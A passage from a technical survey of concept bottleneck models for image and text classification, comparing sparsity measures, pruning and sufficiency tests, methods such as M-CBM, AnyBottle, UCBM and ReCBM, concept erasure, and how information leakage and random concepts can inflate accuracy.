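The average for this photograph is 2.0. A second photograph, of a gull, has concept values of −0.5, 1.0, −1.0 and 2.0. For it, the three classes need 3, 3 and 2 concepts, so NCC over the two photographs is 14/6, or about 2.33. If τ were 1, every nonzero contribution would count and each photograph would give 8/3, the same as NEC. De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC at τ = 1 equals NEC if no concept with a nonzero weight ever has a value of exactly zero.

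They introduced NCC because NEC limits the size of the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows 3 × 5 = 15 nonzero weights. A concept needs at least one nonzero weight to affect the output, so the classifier can use at most 15 concepts, and fewer if classes share them. A classifier with two classes and a single output can use at most five. With 200 bird species, the limit is 1,000, which is rarely a constraint.

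This limit can exclude concepts that a class needs only occasionally. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which appear in ImageNet both peeled and growing in a field. Each photograph may need only a few concepts, but the two kinds need different ones. The effect was clearest on ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images with seven classes, where NEC = 5 permits at most 35 concepts. Their classifier used 29 concepts and reached 69.38% accuracy at NEC = 5, compared with 47 concepts and 72.75% at NCC = 5. On CUB, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 72.54% at NEC = 5 and 73.70% at NCC = 5.

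The drawback of this flexibility is that the concepts outside the 95% can still determine the prediction when two classes have close scores, as the unlisted concepts did for the chipping sparrow. If the absolute contributions to each of two classes total 10 points, the omitted concepts can account for up to 0.5 points in each, so only a lead of more than 1.0 points is certain to remain without them.

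Neither number is a count of all the concepts a decision depends on. In the invented classifier, the duck's score depends only on webbed feet and flat bill, and it is 6.2 for the photograph above. If the value for grey wings rose from 0.2 to 4.0, the duck's score would stay the same, but the gull's would rise from −1.3 to 6.3 and the prediction would change. A classifier with 200 classes compares 200 scores, each computed from its own short list of concepts. On CUB, the NEC = 5 classifier of De Santis and colleagues uses 253 concepts in all. The five or so concepts for each class fully account for its score, but they don't logically guarantee the decision.

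Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to NEC on practical grounds, since controlling it requires changes to training and extra tuning. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy, depends on the total number of concepts m:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β, with k = ⌈log₂ C⌉.

The number k is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish C classes, so k is 8 for 200 classes. With β set to 0.25, a model with 278 concepts and 73.7% accuracy scores about 0.57. The score rewards a small vocabulary but doesn't measure how many concepts a single class or decision uses. Two models with the same accuracy and the same 278 concepts get the same score, even if one uses five of them per class and the other uses all 278.

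### Listing five concepts and using only five

It is simpler to leave the classifier as it is and list its five largest contributions as a short explanation. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues tested whether five concepts per class were enough for existing bottlenecks on CUB. They kept the five largest weights for each class, set the others to zero without retraining, and counted how many predictions changed.

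- LF-CBM changed 49.21% of its decisions.
- LaBo, which scores images against sentences from a language model using CLIP, changed 81.40%.
- LM4CV, which uses a smaller set of concepts and a dense final layer, changed 98.34%.
- VLG-CBM, their own model, trained at NEC = 5, changed 0.12%.

This test measures agreement under masking, so it doesn't show how well five concepts per class could do after retraining. LF-CBM normally has about 30 weights per class, and the test removed roughly five-sixths of them.

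The 0.12% change follows almost directly from the model's design. The model averages five nonzero weights per class, so keeping only the five largest removes very little. Srivastava and colleagues found that most classes had around five nonzero weights and a few had more, which leaves room for small changes. On CUB's test set of about 5,800 photographs, 0.12% is about seven photographs. The figure confirms that a list of five concepts is nearly complete for this model, but it doesn't show whether another network uses the same five.

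One of their example photographs makes the difference between listing and using concrete. LF-CBM's five largest contributions for it were:

- not a brown and white colour scheme, 1.77
- not white and black coloration, 1.66
- iridescent feathers, 1.37
- not a black bib with white stripes, 1.29
- not a black and white colour scheme, 1.01

The contributions of the five listed concepts add up to 7.10, and the unlisted concepts contributed another 4.22, or 37% of the total. When the researchers trained LF-CBM's final layer at NEC = 5, the unlisted concepts contributed nothing. But this training produced a different classifier, and the new list explains that classifier's score rather than the original's. "Not white and black coloration" was gone, presumably because it nearly duplicates another entry, and "not yellowish-brown wings" had replaced it. The contribution of iridescent feathers had fallen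 from 1.37 to 0.27.

LF-CBM was also much less accurate when retrained with five concepts per class. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 74.31% accuracy on CUB for the usual version, while Srivastava and colleagues measured 53.51% at NEC = 5. Five concepts per class were therefore too few for this vocabulary with either method, because cutting the weights changed half of the decisions and refitting them lowered label accuracy by about 21 points.

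The share of the score that a list covers is a poor predictor of how many decisions a model would keep after pruning. For the same photograph, LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 each and the rest contributed 41.25 in total, so the list covered about 0.2% of the score. Yet LaBo kept 18.6% of its decisions in the pruning test, far more than the 0.5% expected from choosing among 200 species at random. The figures differ partly because the list ranks contributions for one image, while the test ranks weights for each class. More generally, a concept that adds the same amount to every class makes up part of every score but doesn't affect which class wins. The unlisted concepts can also offset the listed ones. For a photograph of another bird, LM4CV gave "long, straight orange bill" a contribution of 141.48, while the unlisted concepts added up to −257.02.

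Wong and colleagues ran an earlier form of this test on unnamed features. They first kept only the k features with the largest weights, then removed only those features. They used k = 10 for ImageNet and k = 5 for a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The figures are label accuracies in per cent.

| Task and final layer | All features | Top k only | Top k removed |
|---|---|---|---|
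| ImageNet, dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Film reviews, dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

In the dense film-review classifier, the five most heavily weighted features alone did little better than guessing, and removing them barely changed accuracy, so they were neither sufficient nor necessary. The sparse classifier's accuracy came entirely from five features. On a task with ten kinds of scene, however, a dense layer reached 83.60% accuracy with its top ten features and 83.30% with all of them. It still reached 81.20% without those ten, so they were sufficient but not necessary.

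The result also depends on how the tester ranks the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues ranked them by weight, which gives each class one fixed list. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead kept only the concepts with the highest activations in each image. When five concepts were kept, LF-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. The researchers conclude that weaker activations carry useful information. However, ranking by activation ignores the weights, so it can keep a concept that is strongly present but irrelevant to the classes in question. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking concepts by contribution, the product of activation and weight.

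VLG-CBM nearly matched the standard network's accuracy on CUB with five concepts per class (NEC = 5), reaching 75.79% against 76.70%. However, its training procedure searched for each concept only in images of the classes to which a language model had assigned it, so the concept values could simply encode the class. *Clarity* (2026) describes how a bottleneck can stay accurate and sparse while using semantically incorrect concepts. Concepts with random names can also score well. Accuracy at NEC = 5 is therefore weak evidence about the named concepts unless there is a control for this leakage.

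### Concepts from the backbone's own features

De Santis and colleagues suspected that bottlenecks lose accuracy at this level of sparsity partly because researchers choose the concepts in advance. A concept from a language model may not help with the task or be learnable from the images. Their mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM), presented at ICLR 2026, starts from what the backbone has already learned.

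1. **Extract.** An SAE decomposes the backbone's activations into features.
2. **Prune.** The researchers discard features that are almost never active, up to the point where doing so would noticeably worsen the backbone's loss on reconstructed activations.
3. **Name.** The language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It proposes a short description and may not use class names.
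4. **Merge.** The researchers combine features whose descriptions are nearly identical.
5. **Annotate.** GPT-4.1 marks which images contain each concept, viewing them in grids of 25.
6. **Train.** A new layer learns to predict those marks from the backbone's activations, and an elastic-net classifier learns to predict the class from the new layer's outputs.

This left 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet. In a check against CUB's human annotations, which are noisy, GPT-4.1 was right about 69% of the time with grids and 74% with single images. The researchers kept the grids because single images would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

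They compared M-CBM at NCC = 5 with three earlier kinds of bottleneck. For VLG-CBM they used a variant that checks every image for every concept, which prevents the annotations from encoding the class. DN-CBM uses SAE features from CLIP directly as its concepts. The figures are label accuracies in per cent.

| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box backbone | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
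| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM variant | 69.12 | 64.55 | too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP network | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP network | 38.21 | 35.38 | 46.71 |

M-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck on all three datasets, and came within three points of the black box on CUB and four on ImageNet. The gap on ISIC2018 was larger, at 6.6 points. Some lesion types are much rarer than others in that dataset, so the researchers also averaged accuracy over the classes, which gave 70.14% for M-CBM and 75.37% for the black box. DN-CBM's low figures are harder to interpret because it runs on CLIP, while the others share a different backbone.

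Allowing more concepts helped the weaker methods most. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over six levels of NCC from 5 to 30. On CUB, LF-CBM averaged 71.09%, 13 points above its accuracy at NCC 5, while M-CBM averaged 74.18%, only half a point above its accuracy at NCC 5. The limit of five therefore explains little of M-CBM's remaining gap on CUB. On ISIC2018, the limit did lower M-CBM's accuracy, since its average of 75.51% was almost three points above its result at NCC 5.

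Whether five concepts per class are enough depends on the annotator's names and marks as well as on the backbone. De Santis and colleagues kept the backbone and its SAE features the same but replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model and changed the tool for merging names. Accuracy at NCC = 5 fell to 71.40% on CUB, 67.33% on ISIC2018 and 56.76% on ImageNet. The open-source model tended to give different features similar names, which left 1,768 ImageNet concepts after merging.

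M-CBM's concept layer takes the backbone's original activations as input, rather than the SAE's reconstruction of them, so it could pick up information that the SAE discarded. An average ImageNet image activates about 39 SAE features, so a short M-CBM explanation does not list everything the SAE found.

The short explanations describe the new classifier's own behaviour. In one ISIC2018 example, M-CBM wrongly labelled a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, and its explanation listed "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as a contributing concept. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class, so the concept was necessary for M-CBM's mistake. This intervention didn't test whether anything similar influenced the black box.

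De Santis and colleagues trained the final classifier on the correct labels, and the accuracies in the table measure how often its predictions match those labels. They did not report agreement between M-CBM and the black box. They measured how much of the black box's performance the SAE's reconstructions preserved, but that comparison also uses the correct labels and involves all the SAE features instead of five concepts.

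The accuracies of M-CBM and the black box only loosely limit how often their predictions agree. On CUB, the two models must differ on at least 3.0% of images, the gap between their accuracies, and can differ on up to 49.6%, the sum of their error rates. The range is 4.0% to 51.7% for ImageNet and 6.6% to 47.9% for ISIC2018. M-CBM would approximate the black box well at the low end of these ranges and poorly at the high end. Comparing their predictions on the same test images would show how often they agree.

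## Small concept sets selected to reproduce a model's decisions

A concept-based classifier is more likely to match a model's decisions if it is built using that model's outputs. Several recent methods start with a trained model, or with a bottleneck and all its concepts, and search for a small subset of concepts that gives the same results. AnyBottle trains a new classifier without the remaining concepts, ReCBM marks them as unknown and reruns the same bottleneck, and concept-based abductive explanations erase them from a vision model's activations.

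### Adding one concept at a time

In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues call the black-box classifier the teacher and the concept-based classifier the student. For images, the teacher is a two-layer network on top of a frozen backbone. The candidate concepts are the 8,192 features of an SAE for the same backbone. The SAE processes an image patch by patch, and a feature's value for the whole image is its highest activation on any patch.

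The method adds one feature per round:

1. **Measure what is missing.** A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs Y from C, the values of the features chosen so far. The part it can't predict is the residual, R = Y − (CW + b), where W and b are the fitted weights and constants.
2. **Find the failures.** The method takes the images with the largest residuals. In each one it looks for patches that strongly affect the teacher's score for the correct class but not the student's.
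3. **Make a shortlist.** Features that are strongly active in those patches, in enough of the images, become candidates.
4. **Score the candidates.** Feature j scores ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists its values on all the images. The feature with the highest score joins the set.
5. **Retrain.** The student, a linear classifier, trains again on the enlarged set.

Features score higher when they are active where the fit is poor. Suppose the teacher has one output, and the residuals on four images are 2, −1, −1 and 0. A feature with activation 1 on the first image and 0 elsewhere scores 2. A feature with activation 3 on the first two images and 0 elsewhere scores |6 − 3| / √18, or about 0.7, because it would improve the fit on one image and worsen it on the other.

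The search stops when the student's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when neither accuracy nor fit has improved for several rounds, when no useful candidate remains, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The method then returns the concept set from the round with the best accuracy on validation images, which it doesn't use for training.

A final classifier then trains on this set with nested dropout. At each training step, the method draws a random length l, keeps the first l features in the order it found them, and sets the rest to zero. The finished classifier can therefore work with the first five features, the first 20 or all of them. Setting the later features to zero doesn't create unfamiliar inputs here, because the classifier trained on inputs of the same form.

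The table shows the results on six image tasks. The gap is the student's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) minus the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a version that picked features at random.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Gap | Concepts, random | Gap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
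| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC-7) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

All classes share one set, so the 34 concepts for Imagenette are the total for the task, whereas NEC is a count per class. On the five tasks other than skin lesions, the average accuracy gap was about 0.1 points for both the random version and the full method, but the random version used 192 concepts on average and the full method used 85. On skin lesions, the full method used about as many concepts as the random version but removed most of the accuracy gap.

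Each selection step helped keep the concept set small. The full method chose an average of 145 concepts across all six tasks. It chose 166 without prefiltering the candidates, 191 without searching for patches where teacher and student differ, and 231 with random selection. The average gap widened in the same order, from 0.4 points to 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1.

Accuracy also builds up more slowly on ISIC-7 than on the other datasets. On Imagenette, dog breeds, and the mix of animals and machines, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the student's full accuracy. ISIC-7 needed 135 for 90%, and more than twice as many for 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. The number of concepts needed also depends on the dictionary. De Santis and colleagues used only 47 to classify skin lesions, also into seven classes, but they used a different backbone,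 trained a new concept layer and measured plain accuracy.

Before the search, AnyBottle fine-tunes the SAE so that the teacher gives similar outputs for original and reconstructed activations. Without this step, the skin-lesion gap was 12.4 points, and Imagenette needed 81 concepts instead of 34. The concept sets are therefore small partly because the concepts were adapted to the teacher. Activation strength also matters, since a version with yes-or-no values needed 90 concepts on Imagenette and 335 on flowers.

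Some images need far fewer concepts than the whole set. The final classifier can read the features in order and stop once its confidence in a class passes a threshold. In the examples shown, it passed 90% confidence with two active concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These counts leave out inactive concepts earlier in the order, which also affect the result because activating them would have changed the scores. The threshold applies to the student's confidence, so the gorilla example doesn't establish that two concepts were enough to reproduce the teacher's decision.

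### What matching the teacher's accuracy shows

The method uses the correct labels in the search as well as to train the final classifier. Step 2 uses the patches that affect the score for the correct class, and the method chooses which round's set to return by label accuracy on the validation images. The residual is the main part of the procedure that depends only on the teacher's outputs.

The text experiments used Gemma, a language model, as the backbone. One task was to identify the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, such as background or methods. With a trained two-layer teacher, 100 concepts gave an accuracy of 76.03%, 0.02 percentage points below the teacher's. Even so, the concept-based predictions could differ from the teacher's on up to 48% of sentences, the sum of the two error rates, if the five classes are weighted equally.

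In another version, the teacher was a small Gemma model that had no training for the task and was asked to name the role in one word. It was right about 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The student reached 43.8% with 23 concepts, so the two must disagree on at least 16% of sentences, again with equal weights. The student was the better classifier, but every disagreement is an error if the aim is to explain the teacher. On a second task, sorting news articles into four topics, the student matched both kinds of teacher to within a point, using 94 concepts for the trained one and 30 for the untrained one.

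Stammer and colleagues warn that a student can reproduce a teacher's reliance on a misleading cue, because the search selects concepts that reduce disagreement, whether or not they are correct. However, training the final classifier on the labels can remove some of the teacher's mistakes, which an explanation of the teacher should cover. A more direct test would train the classifier on the teacher's outputs and count how often it agrees with the teacher on new inputs.

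Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use another stopping rule for text in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*. As Stammer and colleagues describe it, the method finds candidate concepts without annotations, ranks them by the importance of their activations, and adds them until a residual branch (a side channel for information the concepts leave out) plateaus. A plateau suggests further concepts of the same kind would add little. It doesn't by itself show the chosen concepts are complete, because the side channel may still carry information that none of the candidates can express.

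### A different set for each image

AnyBottle always uses its concepts in the same order. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) instead choose a separate set for each image. They point out that earlier bottlenecks with few concepts per class still use many concepts per decision. They counted a concept as active if its value and its weight for at least one class were both nonzero. On ImageNet, LF-CBM averaged 4,238 active concepts per image. VLG-CBM averaged 3,019, even at NEC = 5, because the 1,000 classes use different concepts and few concept values are exactly zero.

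UCBM uses non-negative matrix factorisation to break the backbone's activations down into a dictionary of directions. For each image, it measures how closely the activation vector aligns with each direction and subtracts a learned offset. It then keeps the k largest values, sets the others to zero and passes the result to a sparse linear classifier.

UCBM used 1.4% of its 3,000 concepts for each ImageNet image (k = 42) and reached 79.32% accuracy, about half a point below the 79.80% it reached without selection. The black box reached 80.9%. On CUB, UCBM used 32% of its concepts per image and reached 74.96%, against 76.7% for the black box. As with AnyBottle, the classifier was trained on the correct labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with the black box.

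The 42 concepts selected for an image fully account for UCBM's class scores, but they don't logically guarantee them. If an unselected concept's alignment rose far enough, it would replace one of the top 42 and could change the prediction. Schrodi and colleagues chose 42 as a compromise between accuracy and sparsity, so it doesn't measure how many concepts each image needs. In early experiments the classifier relied too heavily on a single concept, so they randomly dropped concepts during training to spread its decisions over more of them.

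### Masking concepts that the model can fill in

Masking a concept with a zero can wrongly signal that the concept is absent. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck in which a concept can instead be unknown. Its concept predictor gives each concept a probability and an uncertainty. A relational module then adjusts the probabilities using learned links between concepts that occur together, imply one another or exclude one another. A confident value for one concept can help fill in an uncertain value for another. The final classifier receives the adjusted probabilities.

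To find a small sufficient set, the researchers first rank the concepts by

score = (average of |∂ℓ/∂p|) × (average of a).

Here ℓ is the model's score for the correct class and p is the concept's adjusted probability, so the first factor measures how sensitive the score is to the concept. The second factor, a, is the weight the module gives to the concept's original value when it computes the adjusted one. A concept ranks high if the score is sensitive to it and its value is hard to infer from the other concepts.

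The search takes the shortest run of top-ranked concepts that passes a test, then tries to drop concepts from it, starting with the lowest-ranked. In the test, the chosen concepts keep their predicted values and count as certain. All others get a probability of 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, and the module fills them in. A set passes if label accuracy and concept F1, which balances missed concepts against false ones, are both at least as high as the full model's on validation images.

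The table gives the number of concepts needed at this level and at three lower ones. WBC is a set of white blood cell images, and the synthetic data describe login attempts.

| Dataset | All concepts | 90% retained | 95% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 24 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| CUB | 112 | 64 | 88 | 94 | 99 |
| Synthetic | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

These sets are large. On CUB, full retention takes 88% of the concepts, and 90% retention takes more than half. On the test images, the 99 CUB concepts gave 101.0% of the full model's label accuracy. Accuracy can rise only if some predictions change, so 100% retention does not mean that every prediction matches the full model's.

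The sets probably owe part of their size to the requirement that they also recover the other concepts. In a separate experiment on CUB, Sui and colleagues marked a random half of the concept values as unknown. The full model restored most of them, with a concept accuracy of 91.5% against 58.0% for a version without any relations, but its label accuracy was only about a point higher (67.3% against 66.2%). A search that required only label accuracy might have found smaller sets.

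Whether a set is sufficient by itself depends on whether we count the module as part of the model. The module fills in the missing values from the chosen concepts, using relations fixed during training, so the chosen values determine the masked model's output. But the final classifier also uses the filled-in values, which the short list leaves out. In the duck detector's dataset, webbed feet and flat bills always occur together. A module trained on that dataset could fill in a flat bill whenever its input included webbed feet, and webbed feet alone would pass the test. For a gull, which has webbed feet but no flat bill, the module would fill in a flat bill, and the output would change from "not a duck" to "duck".

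Sui and colleagues also searched for a separate set for each class. They started with no concepts and repeatedly added the one that most improved the worse of the two retention scores, until both reached 100%. Then they removed any unnecessary concepts. The sets were much smaller, averaging 6.6 concepts for the blood cells and 8.4 for the 166 bird species that had a valid set. No set passed for the other 34 species. The synthetic classes still needed 10.5 of their 12 concepts on average.

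Some of the bird sets contain a single concept, such as a white forehead for the California gull or a white crown for the western gull, even though other species share these features. Such sets could be selected because the search used only images of the class in question, so it would not have penalized a set that led the model to predict "California gull" far too often.

The researchers then tested each set as a detector for its own species, using images of all species. Balanced accuracy averaged 97.4% over the 166 species, but a detector with that score can still raise many false alarms. If it recognised all of the roughly 29 photographs of its own species, it would also accept about 300 of the roughly 5,770 photographs of other species.

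For this test, Sui and colleagues replaced the predicted values of the chosen concepts with the true ones. They followed the standard preparation of CUB, which gives all photographs of a species the same concept values. If they kept those shared values, a detector received the same input for every photograph of a species. The test would then show how well a few attributes separate species in a table of annotations, not whether those attributes are enough to reproduce the model's decisions about photographs.

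### Erasing concepts from a vision model

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's final layers in place, so it can test whether the selected concepts suffice to preserve the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. AnyBottle and UCBM instead train new classifiers, and ReCBM works only for a bottleneck built to handle unknown concepts.

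The researchers look for abductive explanations, the minimal sets of concepts that guarantee an output, in three image classifiers (CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19). Their vocabulary has 150 to 300 words, depending on the model. CLIP's text encoder turns each word into a direction in CLIP's activation space. For the other two models, a learned linear map takes an image's activation vector into that space, where the researchers erase concepts. A second map takes the edited vector back to the model's final layers.

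The researchers call a set of concepts sufficient if the prediction stays the same no matter which of the other concepts they erase. This definition covers only removing concepts, not adding new ones. Fully checking a two-concept set from a vocabulary of 300 would still require testing 2²⁹⁸ combinations, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. With this assumption, they only need to erase all the other concepts together and run the final layers once.

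Canizales and colleagues tested how often the assumption holds, using the 50 most widely applicable sets for a given type of decision. For five images per set, they restored ten random concepts one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 71% to 99% of checks for correctly classified images, but in only 53% for river images that ResNet-18 had mistaken for crops. They take these rates as support for the view that the assumption holds probabilistically. The sets are therefore better described as probably sufficient than as logically sufficient, and even probable sufficiency is doubtful for the river images.

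The result also depends on how the tester erases a concept. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Orthogonal erasure**, their own proposal, makes the smallest change to the activation vector that sets its component along each erased concept to zero and leaves its components along the kept concepts unchanged.
- **SPLiCE** rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few concept directions, sets the weights of the erased concepts to zero, and rebuilds the vector from what remains.
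- **LEACE** uses images labelled for a concept to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect that concept.

Orthogonal erasure and SPLiCE differ in how they treat the part of the activation vector that no word in the vocabulary describes. Suppose an image's vector is (0.6, 0.3, 2.0), where the first entry stands for "harbour", the second for "sea", and the third for something without a name. The model answers "ship" when the entries add up to more than 2.4. Orthogonal erasure keeps the unnamed entry. Erasing "sea" leaves a total of 2.6, so the answer is still "ship", but erasing "harbour" leaves 2.3 and erasing both leaves 2.0, which are too low. The only minimal explanation is therefore {harbour}, although the unnamed entry supplies most of the total. SPLiCE, in simplified form, discards the unnamed entry, so the total is 0.9 even with both concepts kept, and the image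 has no explanation.

Similarly, SPLiCE often changed VGG-19's prediction before the researchers had erased anything, so they dropped the method for that model. More generally, they analysed only images whose prediction stayed the same when every concept was kept, under each erasure method in use, so the findings don't cover other decisions.

The number of minimal sufficient sets varied widely. The table gives the average number found per image by a search that also tried sets from other images of the same type.

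| Type of decision | Orthogonal | SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars classified correctly | 548 | 92 | none found |
| ResNet-18, trucks misclassified | 88 | 45 | none found |
| VGG-19, cats classified correctly | 714 | not used | none found |
| VGG-19, lakes mistaken for pasture | 10,234 | not used | none found |

The search with LEACE found no sufficient sets before the time limit because LEACE's calculations were too slow, so its column doesn't show that none exist. The other columns show that a single decision can have hundreds of minimal explanations. Two particular concepts may be enough to reproduce a decision, but hundreds of other sets could be enough too.

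Canizales and colleagues make this manageable by looking for sets that apply to many images. For each of the four types of decision in the table, there was at least one erasure method for which five or fewer sets were enough for every image to have at least one of them among its explanations. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets did. Many were also plausible, such as {harbour} for ships and {forest} for deer.

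Other sets contained concepts that seem irrelevant to the class. For fields of annual crops, as classified by CLIP, the five most widely applicable sets included {fairy} and {coal}. One set for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as signs that a model relies on misleading cues, but the erasure method could also produce them. If the unnamed part of the activation vector already brings the model close to its original answer, any direction that moves it slightly closer can complete the set, whatever concept the direction is named after. The linear maps may also add errors, and the researchers suggest this is one reason VGG-19 had the fewest plausible explanations.

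## Random concepts and information leakage

A sufficiency test uses the concepts' values but not their names, so a set can pass even if the names are wrong or meaningless. For example, {fairy} and {coal} could each preserve CLIP's decisions about crop fields. One explanation is leakage, where a value carries information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Another is that a bottleneck can have so many values that almost any directions in activation space would preserve the information in the backbone's activations.

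### How concept values carry extra information

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with a classifier that tells cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But suppose the concept layer gives every cat 0.99 for fur and 0.98 for tail, and every dog 0.98 for fur and 0.99 for tail. All four values round to "present", but the final layer can still label every photograph correctly by subtracting the tail value from the fur value.

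Correcting a concept can then cause a mistake. If a user confirms that a dog has fur by setting the fur value to 1, it exceeds the tail value by 0.01 and the label changes to "cat". Joint training encourages such codes because a small shift in the two probabilities barely increases the concept error but greatly reduces the label error.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs when the concept layer never sees the task labels. They generated 900 points with two numerical features. Each point belonged to one of three groups, and membership of each group was a concept. The boundary between the task's two classes cut across the groups, and about 60% of the points were positive. They trained a concept predictor first and then a task classifier on its outputs.

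| Input to the task classifier | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor chose the right group only 87.0% of the time, yet its predicted concepts were far more useful for predicting the label than the true ones. All points in a group have the same true concept values, so from these values alone the classifier can do no better than give the whole group its most common label. The predicted values also vary within a group, depending on where each point lies. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the predicted values, they saw a slightly distorted copy of the original data, in which the task boundary was still easy to find.

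A completeness score would hide this. If the chance level is 60% and the model to explain is the 99.3% classifier, the predicted concepts score about 0.91 and the true ones about 0.37. The score also depends on a design choice unrelated to the concepts. When the researchers forced the predicted values to lie between 0 and 1, task accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%.

Concepts can leak information even if they never occur in the data. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts for deciding whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values were always 0, so using them could give no more than 50% accuracy, but using the predicted probabilities gave 69%. The output for "is a 4" roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied (correlation −0.72), and that direction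 alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

### Why enough random concepts always work

With enough concepts, a bottleneck can match its backbone without learning any concepts at all. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer with random, untrained weights. Suppose the backbone outputs d activations z, and each of k concepts is a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Let f(z) = w·z + b be any linear score computed from the activations. If we fit the best linear score to the random concepts instead, the average squared difference from f is at most

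λmax (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Here λmax is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The theorem assumes that the activations vary at least a little in every direction.

The proof works because a weighted sum of the concepts is also a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that are a combination of the k random directions. If w is such a combination, the final layer can copy it exactly. Otherwise, it can use the closest combination, which misses only the part of w perpendicular to all k directions. That part lies in the remaining d − k dimensions. Because the directions are random, every part of w is equally likely to fall there, so the missing part has an average squared length of (1 − k/d)‖w‖². The resulting error in the score has an average variance of at most λmax times that amount, and the constant term makes the error's mean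 zero. Once k reaches d, the random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the final layer can copy any w exactly.

For example, let f(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated activations with variance 1. Then λmax = 1 and ‖w‖² = 25.

- If the only random concept happens to be z₁, the best fit is 3z₁. It misses 4z₂, and the squared error is 16.
- If the concept happens to be z₂, the best fit is 4z₂ and the error is 9.
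- The errors for any two perpendicular directions add up to 25, so the average over all directions is 12.5. This equals the limit, 1 × (1 − ½) × 25.
- If a second random concept, z₁ + z₂, joins z₁, then f = −1 × z₁ + 4 × (z₁ + z₂), and the error is zero.

With d or more random concepts, the final layer can therefore reproduce the backbone's class scores. The bottleneck would then have a completeness score of 1 and agree with the original network on every input, including its mistakes. Measuring agreement instead of label accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a full set of random directions can pass both tests.

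Actual bottlenecks are often this large. The ResNet-50 used for ImageNet has 2,048 activations, while M-CBM has 2,648 concepts for that dataset and LF-CBM has over 4,500. If their final layers were dense, almost any set of that many directions would match the backbone. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which random words matched carefully chosen concepts once there were roughly half as many concepts as activations. On CUB, M-CBM uses 278 concepts for 512 activations, or about 54%.

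### Random concepts with a sparse final layer

Sparsity weakens this effect because copying w usually requires all the random concepts at once. In a 512-dimensional space, five random directions fixed in advance would capture on average 5/512, or about 1%, of the squared length of w. A sparse final layer does better because it can use the five most helpful directions for each class out of hundreds or thousands, but it can't combine all the available directions.

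Srivastava and colleagues trained sparse final layers on random concepts to measure how much accuracy remains. The table shows label accuracies in per cent at NEC = 5.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
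| ImageNet | trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
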